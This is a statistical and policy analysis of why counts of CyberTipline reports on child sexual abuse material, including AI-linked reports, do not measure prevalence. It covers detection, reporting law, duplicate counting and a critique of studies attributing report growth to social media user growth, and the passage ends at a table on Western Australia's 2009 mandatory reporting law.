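# What counts of platform reports say about the prevalence of child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material

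## How a report reaches the clearinghouse, and why a count of reports is not prevalence

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, videos or other files that sexually depict a child. US law requires online companies that become aware of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that serves as the national clearinghouse. NCMEC receives these reports through the CyberTipline, an online system that also takes reports from the public. It publishes a yearly total, which was 21.3 million for 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. About 1.5 million of those reports had some link to generative AI, software that produces images, video or text on request.

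Campaigners and officials quote the yearly total in press releases and social media posts, often as if it measured the harm itself. After the 2023 figure came out, some people implied that 36 million reports meant 36 million victims. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) call this inaccurate in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. The total depends on how much abuse material people share, but also on how many people use the services that report, how hard those services look for it, what the law requires them to report and how the reporting form divides events into reports. A change in the total may come from any of these factors.

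NCMEC's CyberTipline opened in 1998 and received fewer than 5,000 reports that year. The yearly total passed 1 million in 2014 and reached 36.2 million in 2023, according to NCMEC's *CY 2023 Report to the Committees on Appropriations* (2024). By March 2026, the CyberTipline had received more than 226 million reports in all, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

### A duty to report, without a duty to search

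Section 2258A of Title 18 of the United States Code requires a "provider" to report to the CyberTipline when it gains actual knowledge of an apparent violation of certain child exploitation laws. Providers include social networks, messaging services, cloud storage services and other companies that carry or hold users' files. For most of the section's history, the reportable offences were mainly CSAM offences; the REPORT Act of 2024 added online enticement and child sex trafficking.

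The section expressly does not require providers to search for abuse material, and Grossman and colleagues explain why Congress could hardly have required it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and a private company that searches because the government compels it counts as the government's agent. Courts could then exclude what the company found, and prosecutions would collapse. The searches that produce millions of reports a year are therefore voluntary, and they have to stay voluntary for the evidence to be admissible. The law also lets providers decide what to include in a report.

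This makes the total hard to use as a measurement. Two companies with the same number of users and the same amount of CSAM on their servers can both be within the law even if one files a million reports and the other files none. In 2023 Facebook filed 17.8 million reports, while Apple, which also hosts users' files, filed 267. Grossman and colleagues caution against concluding that Facebook carries the most CSAM, since it may devote more resources to finding and reporting it.

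### One upload, step by step

When a user uploads a picture to a social media service that scans uploads, the service's software computes a hash of the file, which is a short code derived from its contents, and compares it with a list of hashes of known CSAM. This process is called hash matching. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 finds only exact copies, because a change such as resizing the picture produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces similar codes for similar pictures, so it also finds copies that someone has compressed or slightly altered, but it occasionally matches two unrelated images. Companies choose whether to use such lists. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 providers.

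Hash matching cannot find a picture that nobody has put on a list. To find new material, some companies run a classifier, a machine-learning system that flags images likely to be CSAM. Otherwise, the company depends on a complaint from another user, a tip from an outside organisation or its own investigators. If none of these finds the picture, the company doesn't know about it and has no duty to report it, so the picture is missing from the count even though it was uploaded and the child in it was harmed.

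When the software flags a file, an employee may look at it, or the company may send the report automatically to save labour or spare its staff the sight. This choice affects who may legally open the file later. In 2016 one federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC is part of the government, or at least acts on its behalf, and in 2021 another ruled that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the company had opened first. If the company leaves the "File Viewed by Company" box on the report form blank and the file was not publicly available, NCMEC cannot look at the file, and the police generally want a warrant before they do.

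A provider submits a report through a web form or, if it files more than a few a month, through a direct link between computer systems. The report has fields for the user's details, the time, the internet address and the attached files, and boxes that help with sorting, such as "Potential Meme" and "Generative AI". The provider may fill in all of these or very few.

NCMEC's systems then compare the attached files with those its analysts have already labelled, so that staff can concentrate on imagery they have not seen before. NCMEC tries to work out where the user and the child are, and classifies the report as a referral or as informational. A referral contains enough for police to act on, usually user details, imagery and a possible location. An informational report contains too little, or concerns viral imagery that NCMEC has received many times. The law requires NCMEC to make every report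 of either kind available to law enforcement.

Reports with a known American location go mostly to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, and reports with no known location go to federal agencies. Most reports go abroad, because American companies have users around the world. In 2025, 77 percent of reports concerned users outside the United States, 9 percent concerned users inside it, and 14 percent were of unknown origin. A police officer then decides whether to open an investigation, and many reports do not lead to one.

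### Reports, files, offenders and victims

NCMEC's headline total of 21.3 million counts submissions rather than incidents. Providers made 21,181,300 of the submissions and members of the public made 170,193. An incident is one event of suspected exploitation, such as one user uploading one file. A submission may cover one incident or many, and since 2024 providers have been able to bundle the incidents that belong to one viral event into a single submission.

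Providers attached 61.8 million files to their reports in 2025, close to three for every provider report: 29.4 million images, 26.3 million videos and 6.1 million files of other kinds. Many of the images and videos were copies. NCMEC classed 13.9 million of the images (48 percent) and 7.3 million of the videos (28 percent) as unique, a total of 21.2 million out of 55.7 million, so each distinct item arrived between two and three times on average within the year. In an extreme case, imagery of one child has circulated for 20 years and has appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC.

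The number of unique images depends on how duplicates are defined, and NCMEC published two figures for 2023. Of 54.8 million images, 32.3 million (59 percent) were unique if only exact copies counted as duplicates, and 22.4 million (41 percent) were unique if visually similar images counted too. A cropped copy of an earlier image is counted as unique only under the first definition.

Counts of people are much harder to find than counts of reports. A single offender can be the subject of hundreds of reports, and NCMEC publishes no yearly number of distinct offenders. It does count some victims, adding a child to its database when police tell it they have identified one. It added 1,477 children in 2021, 4,464 in 2022 and 1,986 in 2023, while the number of reports rose from 29.4 million to 32.1 million to 36.2 million. Between 2022 and 2023, then, reports increased while the number of newly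 identified victims fell by more than half, so using one as a stand-in for the other would have given the wrong direction. The number of identified victims doesn't measure prevalence either, because it depends on police finding the child and then telling NCMEC.

For 2025, NCMEC graded over 18.8 million reports as referrals and over 4.5 million as informational. Together these make 23.3 million, 2 million more than the 21.3 million reports it received, and the 2025 report does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that some reports were counted more than once. A report can concern an offender in one country and a child in another, and NCMEC then makes it available to police in both. In 2023, the totals for the different groups of agencies added up to 36.52 million, against 36.21 million reports received, and NCMEC's notes on differences between its datasets confirm that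 a report relevant to several jurisdictions is counted in the total for each. But the excess was under 1 percent in 2023 and about 9 percent in 2025. If double counting is the whole explanation, it has become roughly ten times as common, and NCMEC has not said so. Until NCMEC explains the excess, it would be a mistake to divide 18.8 million by 21.3 million and conclude that 88 percent of reports were good enough to refer.

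A few companies file most of the reports. More than 2,000 providers have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 filed any reports in 2025, and five of those accounted for more than 75 percent of the total. In 2022 the top five accounted for more than 90 percent. Of the 245 companies that filed in 2023, 41 percent sent 20 reports or fewer. One company's engineering decision can therefore change the national total. If Facebook had changed its scanning in 2023 and caught half as much, the total would have fallen by 8.9 million reports, more than all the companies other than Facebook and Instagram filed combined.

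### What goes into the count

Prevalence is the proportion of a defined population affected in a defined period. It could be the proportion of children who appear in CSAM in a given year, of a service's users who share it, of files on a server that contain it, or of page views that show it. Each of these has a different denominator and gives a different answer. A count of reports has no denominator, and it includes only what companies noticed and reported.

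It helps to write the count out as a product. For one service in one year:

**R = U × v × d × s × k + F**

- **R** is the number of reports.
- **U** is the number of users.
- **v** is the number of actual incidents per user.
- **d** is the detection rate, the share of those incidents that the provider notices.
- **s** is the share of noticed incidents that the provider reports.
- **k** is the number of reports per reported incident.
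- **F** is the number of false reports, those with no real incident behind them.

The formula is true by definition. U times v gives all the incidents that occurred, multiplying by d leaves the ones somebody noticed, multiplying by s leaves the ones the provider passed on, and multiplying by k converts incidents into submissions. The formula is useful because anyone who uses it to explain a change in R must say which factor changed.

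Of the terms on the right, v is closest to prevalence. But v is the same whether one user uploads a hundred times or a hundred users upload once each, even though the share of users involved is very different. It also doesn't distinguish between motives. Sharing CSAM is illegal whatever the intention, so someone who shares an image in outrage, or as a tasteless joke, adds to v as much as a trader does. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) says that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, examined 150 accounts it had reported and judged that more than 75 percent showed no malicious intent. That figure rests on a small sample and Meta's own judgement.

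The evidence on the other terms is patchy. Companies publish numbers of users, so U is roughly known. Providers must report the CSAM they find, but s can still fall well short of 1 when they have more matches than their staff can review. Grossman and colleagues heard of a company that switched on PhotoDNA and within 90 minutes had enough matches, many of them false, to occupy its moderators for eight months. Bundling pushes k below 1, and duplicate reports push it above 1, for example when a provider and a member of the public both report the same upload.

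Reversed decisions give some evidence of F. In 2023, by Grimm's tabulation, Meta reversed 3.1 percent of the content removals it had made for child sexual exploitation, and Pinterest reversed 12.8 percent of its account closures. A company may never discover some of its mistakes, so these are not rates of false reporting, but they do show that the mistakes are not negligible. As for d, Grimm found no data on what companies miss, and none on prevalence. Meta publishes prevalence estimates for other kinds of prohibited content but not for this kind.

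An invented example shows how far R and v can part company. Imagine a service over two years, with these figures:

| Term | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users (U) | 100 million | 120 million | 1.20 | +0.182 |
| Incidents per user (v) | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | +0.916 |
| Share reported (s) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
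| Reports per incident (k) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | +0.223 |
| False reports (F) | 20,000 | 60,000 | 3.00 | |
| **Reports (R)** | **200,000** | **600,000** | **3.00** | **+1.099** |

In the first year there are 1 million incidents on the service. The company notices 200,000 and reports 180,000, and another 20,000 false reports bring the total to 200,000. In the second year there are 960,000 incidents, a fall in both the absolute number and the rate per user. But the company has bought better software and now notices 480,000 incidents. It reports 432,000 of them in 540,000 submissions, and another 60,000 false reports bring the total to 600,000. A newspaper could truthfully write that reports of child abuse on the service had tripled, even though abuse on the service had declined.

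The growth factors in the table multiply to 3.00 (1.20 × 0.80 × 2.50 × 1.00 × 1.25). The percentage changes in the five terms (+20, −20, +150, 0 and +25) add up to 175 percent, while the actual rise was 200 percent. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, which shows how much each term contributed. The five natural logarithms add up to 1.099, the logarithm of 3, and detection contributes 0.916 of that, or 83 percent. The fall in incidents per user and the rise in reports per incident cancel exactly. This sum covers only the product, because F is added separately. It matches the growth in R here because F happened to triple too.

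An outsider has to work through the example in reverse. Even an analyst who knew R, U, s, k and F for the second year, which is far more than anyone outside a company really knows, could work out only that v × d = 0.004. If the company detects half of all incidents, v is 0.008, but if it detects a tenth, v is 0.04, five times as much. More reports of the same kind can't show which value is right. Determining v requires a separate estimate of d, for instance from a hand-checked random sample of files, or a measurement of the harm that doesn't rely on reports.

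The national total is a sum of such products, one for every company, so it also depends on which services people use. If people move from a service that scans very little to one that scans everything, R rises even if they otherwise behave as before and no company changes its software.

### NCMEC's own warning

NCMEC's guidance for people who use its data, *Thoughtful Data Analysis*, says that report volume represents only the level of reporting. It does not measure the prevalence of any crime, the number of children abused or exploited, the number of CSAM images and videos online, or the number of cases that police open. It is also not a comprehensive indicator of how much or how little exploitation occurs on a given platform or in a given country. NCMEC's *Data Insights* page applies the same warning to all its figures, including the number of reported files.

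The guidance also compares India and Bangladesh. In 2023 the CyberTipline received 8.9 million reports for India and 2.5 million for Bangladesh, but Bangladesh had the higher rate, with 14.55 reports per 1,000 people against India's 6.3. NCMEC offers this rate as a better guide to the burden on each country's police, which is a fair use of it. It is still a rate of reporting, because dividing R by population supplies the missing denominator but does not change d, s, k or F.

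Elsewhere NCMEC has been less careful. Its *CyberTipline 2022 Report* (2023) observes that a company's numbers may be high because it makes robust efforts to find abusive content. The same page states that the data proves "the problem continues to grow", and that the known extent of exploitation is just the tip of the iceberg. The second claim is a reasonable inference, because most technology companies, by NCMEC's account, do not search, so a great many incidents must go unnoticed. But the data does not prove growth, since reports would also rise if companies found a larger share of the material each year, even if the total did not grow.

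### The Stanford study of report quality

In April 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on internet abuse, published the fullest outside account of how the system works in practice. For this study, Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including platform employees, police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and NCMEC staff, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. About a quarter of the people they approached agreed to talk, and only eight of those interviewed had worked in American law enforcement, so the study is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. It describes the system before the REPORT Act.

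The volume of reports overwhelmed the police, but according to the study, the main problem was that officers could not tell which reports to pursue. An officer may have two reports, each about one user who uploaded one file. Nothing in them shows that one will lead nowhere and that the other, if investigated, will uncover a person who is abusing a child. One interviewee said that reports range from "bike theft to intelligence gold". An officer at a local department called 90 percent of the reports he received garbage, even though a task force had already chosen which ones to send on. An officer in a better-funded department thought very few were truly unusable.

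The companies were partly responsible. Many left important fields blank or filled them in wrongly, and some did not tick the box for memes, so officers spent hours closing reports about pictures that users had shared as jokes. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of the study, adds that a company that files many reports does not necessarily file good ones.

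Companies have an incentive to report too much. Suppose a moderator can't tell whether the person in an explicit picture is 17 or 22. If the company reports the picture and the person is 22, the police have to spend time on it, but if the company doesn't report it and the person is 17, the company may have broken the law. One platform employee told the researchers that it was best to over-report, then asked them whether that was right. Over-reporting raises F in the formula, and a new penalty or a frightening headline could raise it further even if users' behaviour stayed the same.

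Some of the faults have since been addressed. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, noted that the REPORT Act extended how long providers must keep reported material from 90 days to a year; under the old limit, it had often disappeared before the police asked for it. An industry body also published free guidance on how to file a usable report. Complaints about quality have continued despite these changes. In 2025 more than 10 percent of provider reports lacked enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place, and in April 2026 The Washington Times (2026) reported that some large companies were flooding investigators with "innocuous" images of children or adults.

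### What the count is good for

There is a good case for publishing and tracking the number of reports, because it measures workload. NCMEC must process and pass on every report, and police have to open, grade or close a great many of them. For a legislature deciding how many analysts and detectives to pay for, R is the relevant quantity, whatever mixture of U, v and d produced it. Country totals serve the same purpose for foreign police, as long as readers remember that they count deliveries.

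Reports also give police leads, and some help them bring a child to safety. In 2025 NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports to police as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Grossman and colleagues describe a report about a single uploaded image that led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. An officer on one state's task force estimated that 3.8 percent of the reports it received in 2022 led to rescuing a child or helping one who was being blackmailed with sexual images. Estimates of the share of American reports that lead to an arrest range from 5 to 7.6 percent. These percentages look low, but most of the people who gave them to the researchers thought the system was worth having, and many believed police would find more if they had more time.

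Nobody can calculate how much more, because police rarely tell NCMEC what became of a report and have no general duty to do so. In 2023, the American task forces returned 312,343 pieces of feedback on some 909,000 reports. Police outside the United States received 33.5 million reports and returned 76,683 pieces of feedback, or about one for every 437 reports.

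## Rising reports and the growth of social media, 2014 to 2023

Reports to the CyberTipline rose from 1.1 million in 2014 to 36.2 million in 2023, and headlines described an internet "overrun" with abuse images. Social media gained almost three billion users over the same period. At a constant number of reports per user, the total would have grown without any change in how people behaved. User growth certainly contributed to the rise, but it explains the smaller part of it, according to figures in a study by Grimm, a researcher at Charles University in the Czech Republic and a former Facebook engineer. The study itself concluded that growth in user accounts "largely" drove the rise.

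### Twenty-six years of counts

The study combines NCMEC's yearly totals, which go back to 1998, with the figures that 15 technology companies and two nonprofits (NCMEC itself and the Wikimedia Foundation) have disclosed about child sexual exploitation. Together, the companies and the Wikimedia Foundation file more than 97 percent of all reports.

The totals seem to be an accurate record of what companies submitted. Seven companies publish their own numbers of reports, so Grimm could compare 27 yearly figures with NCMEC's. All but two agreed to within 5 percent. The widest gap was for the owner of Pornhub in 2020, when NCMEC counted 13,229 reports and the company counted 4,171. Pornhub said it had submitted the same reports several times "in an abundance of caution". Without the two outliers, the companies' figures were on average 1.2 percent lower than NCMEC's, a difference far too small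 to matter when reports rose 33-fold.

For 15 years the CyberTipline was a fairly small operation. NCMEC received 112,017 reports in 2004, slightly fewer in 2008, and 505,280 in 2013. The number then doubled in one year and quadrupled in the next. Grimm therefore splits the history into two periods, with the break between 2013 and 2014, and fits a straight line to each. The line for the second period rises by 3.93 million reports a year. Here are NCMEC's counts beside that line, in millions and rounded:

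| Year | Reports | Change on previous year | Fitted line | Gap from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.2 | +0.9 |
| 2015 | 4.4 | +3.3 | 4.1 | +0.3 |
| 2016 | 8.3 | +3.9 | 8.1 | +0.2 |
| 2017 | 10.2 | +1.9 | 12.0 | −1.8 |
| 2018 | 18.5 | +8.2 | 15.9 | +2.5 |
| 2019 | 17.0 | −1.5 | 19.9 | −2.9 |
| 2020 | 21.8 | +4.8 | 23.8 | −2.0 |
| 2021 | 29.4 | +7.6 | 27.7 | +1.7 |
| 2022 | 32.1 | +2.7 | 31.6 | +0.4 |
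| 2023 | 36.2 | +4.2 | 35.6 | +0.6 |

The line fits the decade well, but individual years are erratic. The total for all companies is much smoother than the figures for most single companies, which do not follow a straight line and do not always rise.

### Linear or exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly if it rises by the same amount every year, and exponentially if it rises by the same percentage, so that the yearly increase keeps getting larger. The best-known claim that reports grew exponentially comes from *Rethinking the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Imagery on the Internet* (Bursztein, Bright and colleagues, 2019). Five of its nine authors worked at NCMEC, three at Google and one at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for finding abuse material. They analysed the metadata of 23.4 million reports that NCMEC received between March 1998 and September 2017, and found that the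 number of reports grew by a median of 51 percent a year.

This was a reasonable description of the past but would have been a very poor forecast. Between 1998 and 2017 the total grew by an average of about 50 percent a year, although it stagnated for several years in the middle. At 51 percent a year, the 10.2 million reports of 2017 would have become 121 million by 2023, more than three times the real number. For the years from 2014, Grimm found that an exponential curve had a mean squared error 15 times as large as the straight line's, or 6.5 times when the fit was weighted. NCMEC nevertheless told Congress in its report for 2023 that volume had "increased exponentially".

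Neither curve measures the amount of abuse, though both papers are occasionally worded as if it did. Bursztein and colleagues state that abuse imagery itself has grown exponentially, but they also name automated detection by companies as a major contributor to the growth they observed. Companies' reports first outnumbered the public's in July 2009, around the time Microsoft released PhotoDNA, and then grew by an average of 101 percent a year. Much of that growth is a rise in d, the formula's term for the share of incidents that companies notice.

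Grimm makes the opposite mistake, arguing that because reports grew linearly, there has been no "explosion" of CSAM. But linear growth from 1.1 million to 36.2 million reports is still an enormous increase, and if reports are a poor measure of how much CSAM exists, their linear growth can't show that the amount did not explode.

### How much the growth in users explains

The total number of reports equals the number of accounts multiplied by the number of reports per account. According to Grimm, reports per 1,000 accounts rose from "roughly one to almost eight" over the decade. That rise is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that most of the growth in reports came from growth in the number of accounts.

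The account totals in Grimm's (2024) dataset, *Diaphanous*, come from *Digital 2024*, a yearly survey of digital media. DataReportal's *5 billion social media users* (2024), which presents the survey's results, gives 5.04 billion users at the start of 2024, 266 million more than a year earlier, which implies 4.77 billion at the start of 2023. The 2014 total has to be calculated from figures in *The Evolution of Digital, Social & Mobile* (2017) by Kepios, the firm that compiles the data. There were just under 1.5 billion users in January 2012, about 650,000 more joined every day that year, and about 130 million more joined in 2013. Together, these figures give about 1.86 billion users at the start of 2014.

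| | 2014 | 2023 | Growth factor | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1.86 billion | 4.77 billion | 2.57 | 0.94 | 27% |
| Reports per 1,000 accounts | 0.59 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 2.55 | 73% |
| **Reports** | **1.11 million** | **36.2 million** | **32.7** | **3.49** | **100%** |

The increase in accounts explains a little over a quarter of the growth in reports. This share comes from the logarithms, as in the invented example. If the number of reports per account had stayed at its 2014 level, NCMEC would have received about 2.8 million reports in 2023.

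Growth in accounts explains a larger share of the increase in reports under Grimm's rounded figures. If reports per 1,000 accounts rose from one to eight, the number of accounts grew by a factor of about four, which would explain 40 percent of the growth in reports, still less than half. But one report per 1,000 accounts in 2014 implies only 1.1 billion accounts, and Kepios put the number above 2 billion by that August.

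The result depends on the starting year, and a later start is more favorable to Grimm's conclusion. Between 2014 and 2016, the number of accounts grew by about a quarter, while reports per 1,000 accounts rose from 0.6 to 3.6. Most of the increase that needs explaining happened in those two years. User growth explains half of the increase in reports after 2016, when there were about 2.3 billion accounts, and 42 percent of the increase after 2017.

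The result is similar for Meta alone. Its reports almost doubled between 2019 and 2023, from 15.9 million to 30.7 million. Grimm estimates that the share of the world's population using a Meta service each month rose from 37 to 49 percent over the same years. Including population growth of about 4 percent, Meta's user base grew by a factor of roughly 1.38, which accounts for just under half of the increase in its reports. This comparison is more closely matched than the global one because it counts only people who use the services that filed the reports. The worldwide account total includes users in China, where the companies in the study don't run the social networks they report from.

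Growth in accounts may explain more of the rise in reports than the 2.57-fold growth in users does. DataReportal adds up the users of the most popular platform in each country, so its total is closer to a number of people than to a number of accounts. A typical user is active on 6.7 platforms a month, and if people used fewer in 2014, the number of accounts has grown more than 2.57-fold. But account growth cannot explain the whole rise. The number of platforms per user would also have had to grow 12.8-fold, from about 0.5 in 2014, which is impossible because every user is on at least one platform.

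### Why the correlation is weak evidence

Grimm argues for a causal link mainly on the grounds that the numbers of accounts and reports are closely correlated and that social media companies file most of the reports. The second point is a good one because more users will produce more reports, other things being equal, but the correlation adds little to the argument.

A correlation coefficient measures whether two series are above their own averages at the same time. Any series that climbs steadily for ten years is below its average in the early years and above it in the later ones, so two such series will have a correlation close to 1, whatever they measure. Reports from 2014 to 2023 have a correlation of 0.99 with the calendar year, so they would correlate just as well with anything else that rose in a straight line. Ten data points with a shared upward trend therefore provide very little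 information about causes.

A better test is whether reports grew unusually fast in the years when accounts did. Reports rose by 81 percent in 2018 and fell by 8 percent in 2019, but the number of people on social media had no similar jump or fall. User growth may well drive the long-run trend in reports, but it does not explain the large yearly changes around that trend.

Grimm also points out that growth in the worldwide number of internet users did not accelerate similarly around 2014, which suggests that social media in particular mattered. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because other things changed around then too, including the scanning of uploads.

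The other is a comparison of countries. Members of the Arab League took between 9 and 14 of the top 20 places for reports per head in each year from 2019 to 2023. Seven of them were also among the ten countries with the most social media accounts per head in 2023, but only five were in 2022 and three in 2021. The comparison is also flawed because both rankings divide by the same population figure. If that figure is too low for a country, its reports per head and accounts per head will both be too high, and the two will appear to be related. In the United Arab Emirates, the number of accounts equals 112.3 percent of the official population, and DataReportal suggests that this is because official counts miss many foreign residents.

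### The pandemic

Grimm found no sign in the yearly totals that the Covid-19 pandemic caused a surge in online abuse. Police forces, hotline staff and academics have said that it did, because children and offenders spent more time at home. The total for 2020 was 1.2 standard deviations below the fitted line, and the total for 2021 was 1.0 above it. Distances from the line ranged from −1.7 to +1.5 over the ten years, so neither pandemic year was unusual.

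This reading is fair, but it can rule out only a very large effect. Annual counts typically differ from the line by about 1.8 million reports, so the pandemic could have added a million reports to either year undetected. Grimm also notes that the rise from 2019 to 2020 was modest by the decade's standards, but does not discuss the rise in 2021, when reports increased by 7.6 million, more than in any other year except 2018. The record increase in 2018 happened without a pandemic, so an increase as large as the one in 2021 could too.

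Europol, the EU's police agency, published monthly counts of the CyberTipline reports that reached European police in the first half of 2020. They show a fivefold spike in March only. Grimm accepts the pandemic as the most plausible cause but argues that the spike was too brief to affect the year's total.

The world total would hide such a rise. A month at five times the normal level adds four months' worth of reports, which would raise the year's total for those countries by a third. But Europe accounted for only 6 percent of reports in the data of Bursztein and colleagues, so a rise of a third there would add 2 percent to the world total, or about 400,000 reports in 2020. That is well within the normal variation.

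The pandemic might also have increased the amount of material while reducing the capacity to find and report it. Grimm considers this unlikely, but it is hard to dismiss entirely because capacity fell in at least one part of the system. NCMEC says that from March 2020 to March 2022, working from home limited its review of material seized by police.

Other evidence for a lasting surge is weak. Grimm points out that Europol and Interpol both relied on graphs of activity on file-sharing networks. The activity in these graphs rises and falls in regular waves, and it happened to be rising between February and April 2020. The two agencies seem to have used the same data, yet the numbers on Interpol's axis are about 5,700 times as large as those on Europol's.

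### What could raise the rate per account

Most of the growth comes from a rise in reports per account, so explaining that rise is the more important problem. Grimm calls it "critical future work". There are several possible explanations, which can all be partly true.

**More scanning.** The figures for individual companies, available from 2019, show changes too large to be explained by changes in the number of users. Twitter, now X, filed 98,050 reports in 2022 and 870,503 in 2023. Omegle, a video chat service, filed 46,924 in 2021, 608,601 in 2022 and 188,102 in 2023, the year it closed. TikTok's reports rose almost a thousandfold, from 596 in 2019 to 590,376 in 2023, while its user base grew greatly but by less than that. Together, companies other than Meta filed five times as many reports in 2023 as in 2019, most likely because they changed what they looked for or how readily they reported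 it.

No public data break down the jump in reports between 2014 and 2016 by company. Better detection is a strong candidate explanation for this jump too, given what Bursztein and colleagues found about the years after 2009, but nobody outside the companies can say how much it contributed.

Repeat copies of the same files cannot explain the recent increase in reports, though they may have contributed before 2020. The same picture can generate thousands of reports, so wider recirculation would raise the total even if nobody made anything new. But Grimm calculates that each distinct file was submitted an average of 2.39 times in 2020 and 2.09 times in 2023. If visually similar files count as copies, the average fell from 4.62 to 3.10. Counted this second way, the number of distinct images and videos rose by 53 percent between 2021 and 2023, from 22.0 million to 33.6 million, while reports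 rose by 23 percent. Whether the extra distinct files reflect more new material or better tools for finding it remains unknown.

US law also covers sexual images that teenagers take of themselves. Grimm cites three reviews, published between 2018 and 2022, which put the share of adolescents who had sent such images at 14.8, 14 and 19.3 percent. That is enough to generate a great many reports, but the differences between these estimates are small compared with the more than twelvefold rise in the number of reports per account. Teenagers' images could explain that rise only if companies had also become much better at detecting them.

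The best-known evidence on motives is a review that Meta published in 2021. Its staff distinguished users who intend to harm children from users who probably do not but whose behaviour is still a problem. The second group includes teenagers who exchange images consensually and people who share an image in outrage or as a joke. Meta reviewed 150 accounts that it had reported in July and August 2020 and January 2021, and placed more than 75 percent of them in the second group. In a separate count covering October and November 2020, it found that 90 percent of the material it reported was identical or visually similar to material it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half of the material reported in those two months, as Grimm noted in the paper's first version.

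Meta's review of 150 accounts matters for the total because Meta filed more than nine in ten reports at the time. It also suggests that the number of uploads can be a very poor measure of the number of dangerous people. Grimm concludes from it that most CSAM incidents have little to do with sexual exploitation, but the review supports a weaker claim. Even if the 150 accounts were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. Meta's staff inferred intent from context and other behaviour, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. A person without malicious intent, such as someone who shares a video out of outrage, can still harm the child in it. The review also covers only a few months of one company's reports. It may be some evidence of the mix of motives in 2020, but without a similar review from 2014 it can't show that the mix changed, as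 it would need to have done to explain the rise in reports.

None of this rules out a real increase in abuse. NCMEC opens a file, which it calls a series, for images of a child whom police have not yet identified. It opened 5,139 series in 2021, 6,692 in 2022 and 8,160 in 2023. This 59 percent rise in two years is worrying, and it concerns children rather than uploads. However, NCMEC's pandemic restrictions ended during this period, and NCMEC attributes the higher numbers in its review work to the return to the office, so this count too rose partly because more staff were available to do the work.

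Grimm compares the rate of online reports with estimates of offline sexual exploitation in the United States, which range from 1 to 2 incidents a year per 1,000 children, or less than half an incident per 1,000 people. The online rate appears more than ten times as high. Grimm finds it implausible that social media has turned so many people into predators, and concludes that other factors must explain the difference. The conclusion may be right, but the comparison does not support it, because the offline rate counts incidents of abuse against children while the online rate counts notices about files. The abuse of a single child can lead to reports for decades.

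### What a denominator does

Dividing by the number of accounts removes only U from the formula. A rate of 7.6 reports per 1,000 accounts therefore does not mean that 7.6 of every 1,000 accounts shared CSAM. At Discord, a chat service, the number of accounts reported each year was 34 to 83 percent of the number of reports, so each reported account generated an average of 1.2 to 2.9 reports, depending on the year.

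The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison. In NCMEC's example from 2023, India had more than three times as many reports as Bangladesh, but Bangladesh had more than twice as many per person. For the period up to 2017, Bursztein and colleagues found 40.5 reports per 1,000 internet users in Bangladesh, more than three times the 11.9 in India. The two comparisons cover different periods, but counting only internet users widens the gap because a smaller share of people were online in Bangladesh than in India.

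Each of these figures is correct, but they measure different things. Reports per head measure the burden on the police, which was heavier in 45 other countries than in India. The rate per internet user comes closest to comparing how people behave online, but it also depends on which services they use and how thoroughly those services search for abuse material. Thailand had 63.8 reports per 1,000 internet users and the United States had 3.3, but this does not show that Thai users were 19 times as likely to share abuse material.

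### Two forecasts

Trends in reports have been a poor basis for prediction. In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Grimm observed that growth had been slowing and expected the slowdown to continue in the figures for 2023, mainly because Meta was removing fewer images and videos. Meta removed 63.3 million in 2023, down from 105.8 million in 2022, but it filed 3.5 million more reports, and the national total grew faster than it had in 2022.

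Grimm rewrote the paper in December 2024, and that version was still the latest in January 2026. It extends the straight-line trend into the future. If reports kept rising by 3.93 million a year, NCMEC would have to process 7.5 more reports a minute each year than the year before. Growth would stop only when no new users were left to join, at up to 2.74 times the 2023 volume, or about 99 million reports.

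The line gives 39.5 million reports for 2024 and 43.4 million for 2025. Instead the total fell in 2024, partly because companies could now bundle incidents, and in 2025 it was 21.3 million, about half the predicted number. DataReportal's *Global social media statistics* shows the number of users still growing by 2.7 percent a year, so the 41 percent drop in reports between 2023 and 2025 must have come from some other term in the formula.

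## New duties to report: Western Australia in 2009 and the United States in 2024

A legal duty to report abuse should increase the number of reports even if the amount of abuse stays the same. It raises s, the share of noticed incidents that people report, and may also raise d if people start to look harder. In May 2024, the US Congress required online companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, and both kinds of report have multiplied since. There is very little public information about what became of those reports. Child welfare agencies investigate many of the reports they receive and record the results, so the best evidence on the effects of a new duty comes from reports of offline abuse.

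### Western Australia's duty of 2009

On 1 January 2009 Western Australia began to require doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report child sexual abuse if they believed on reasonable grounds that it had happened or was happening. Before that, nobody in the state had a legal duty to report it. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification* (Mathews, Lee and Norman, 2016) counts the reports these professions made in the three years before the law and the four years after it, how many of those reports the state investigated, and how many investigations substantiated (officially confirmed) the suspicion.

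| Yearly average | 2006–08 | 2009–12 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 662 | 2,448 | 3.7 |
| Investigated reports | 451 | 1,363 | 3.0 |
| Substantiated reports | 160 | 327 | 2.0 |
| Investigated, as a share of reports | 68% | 56% | |
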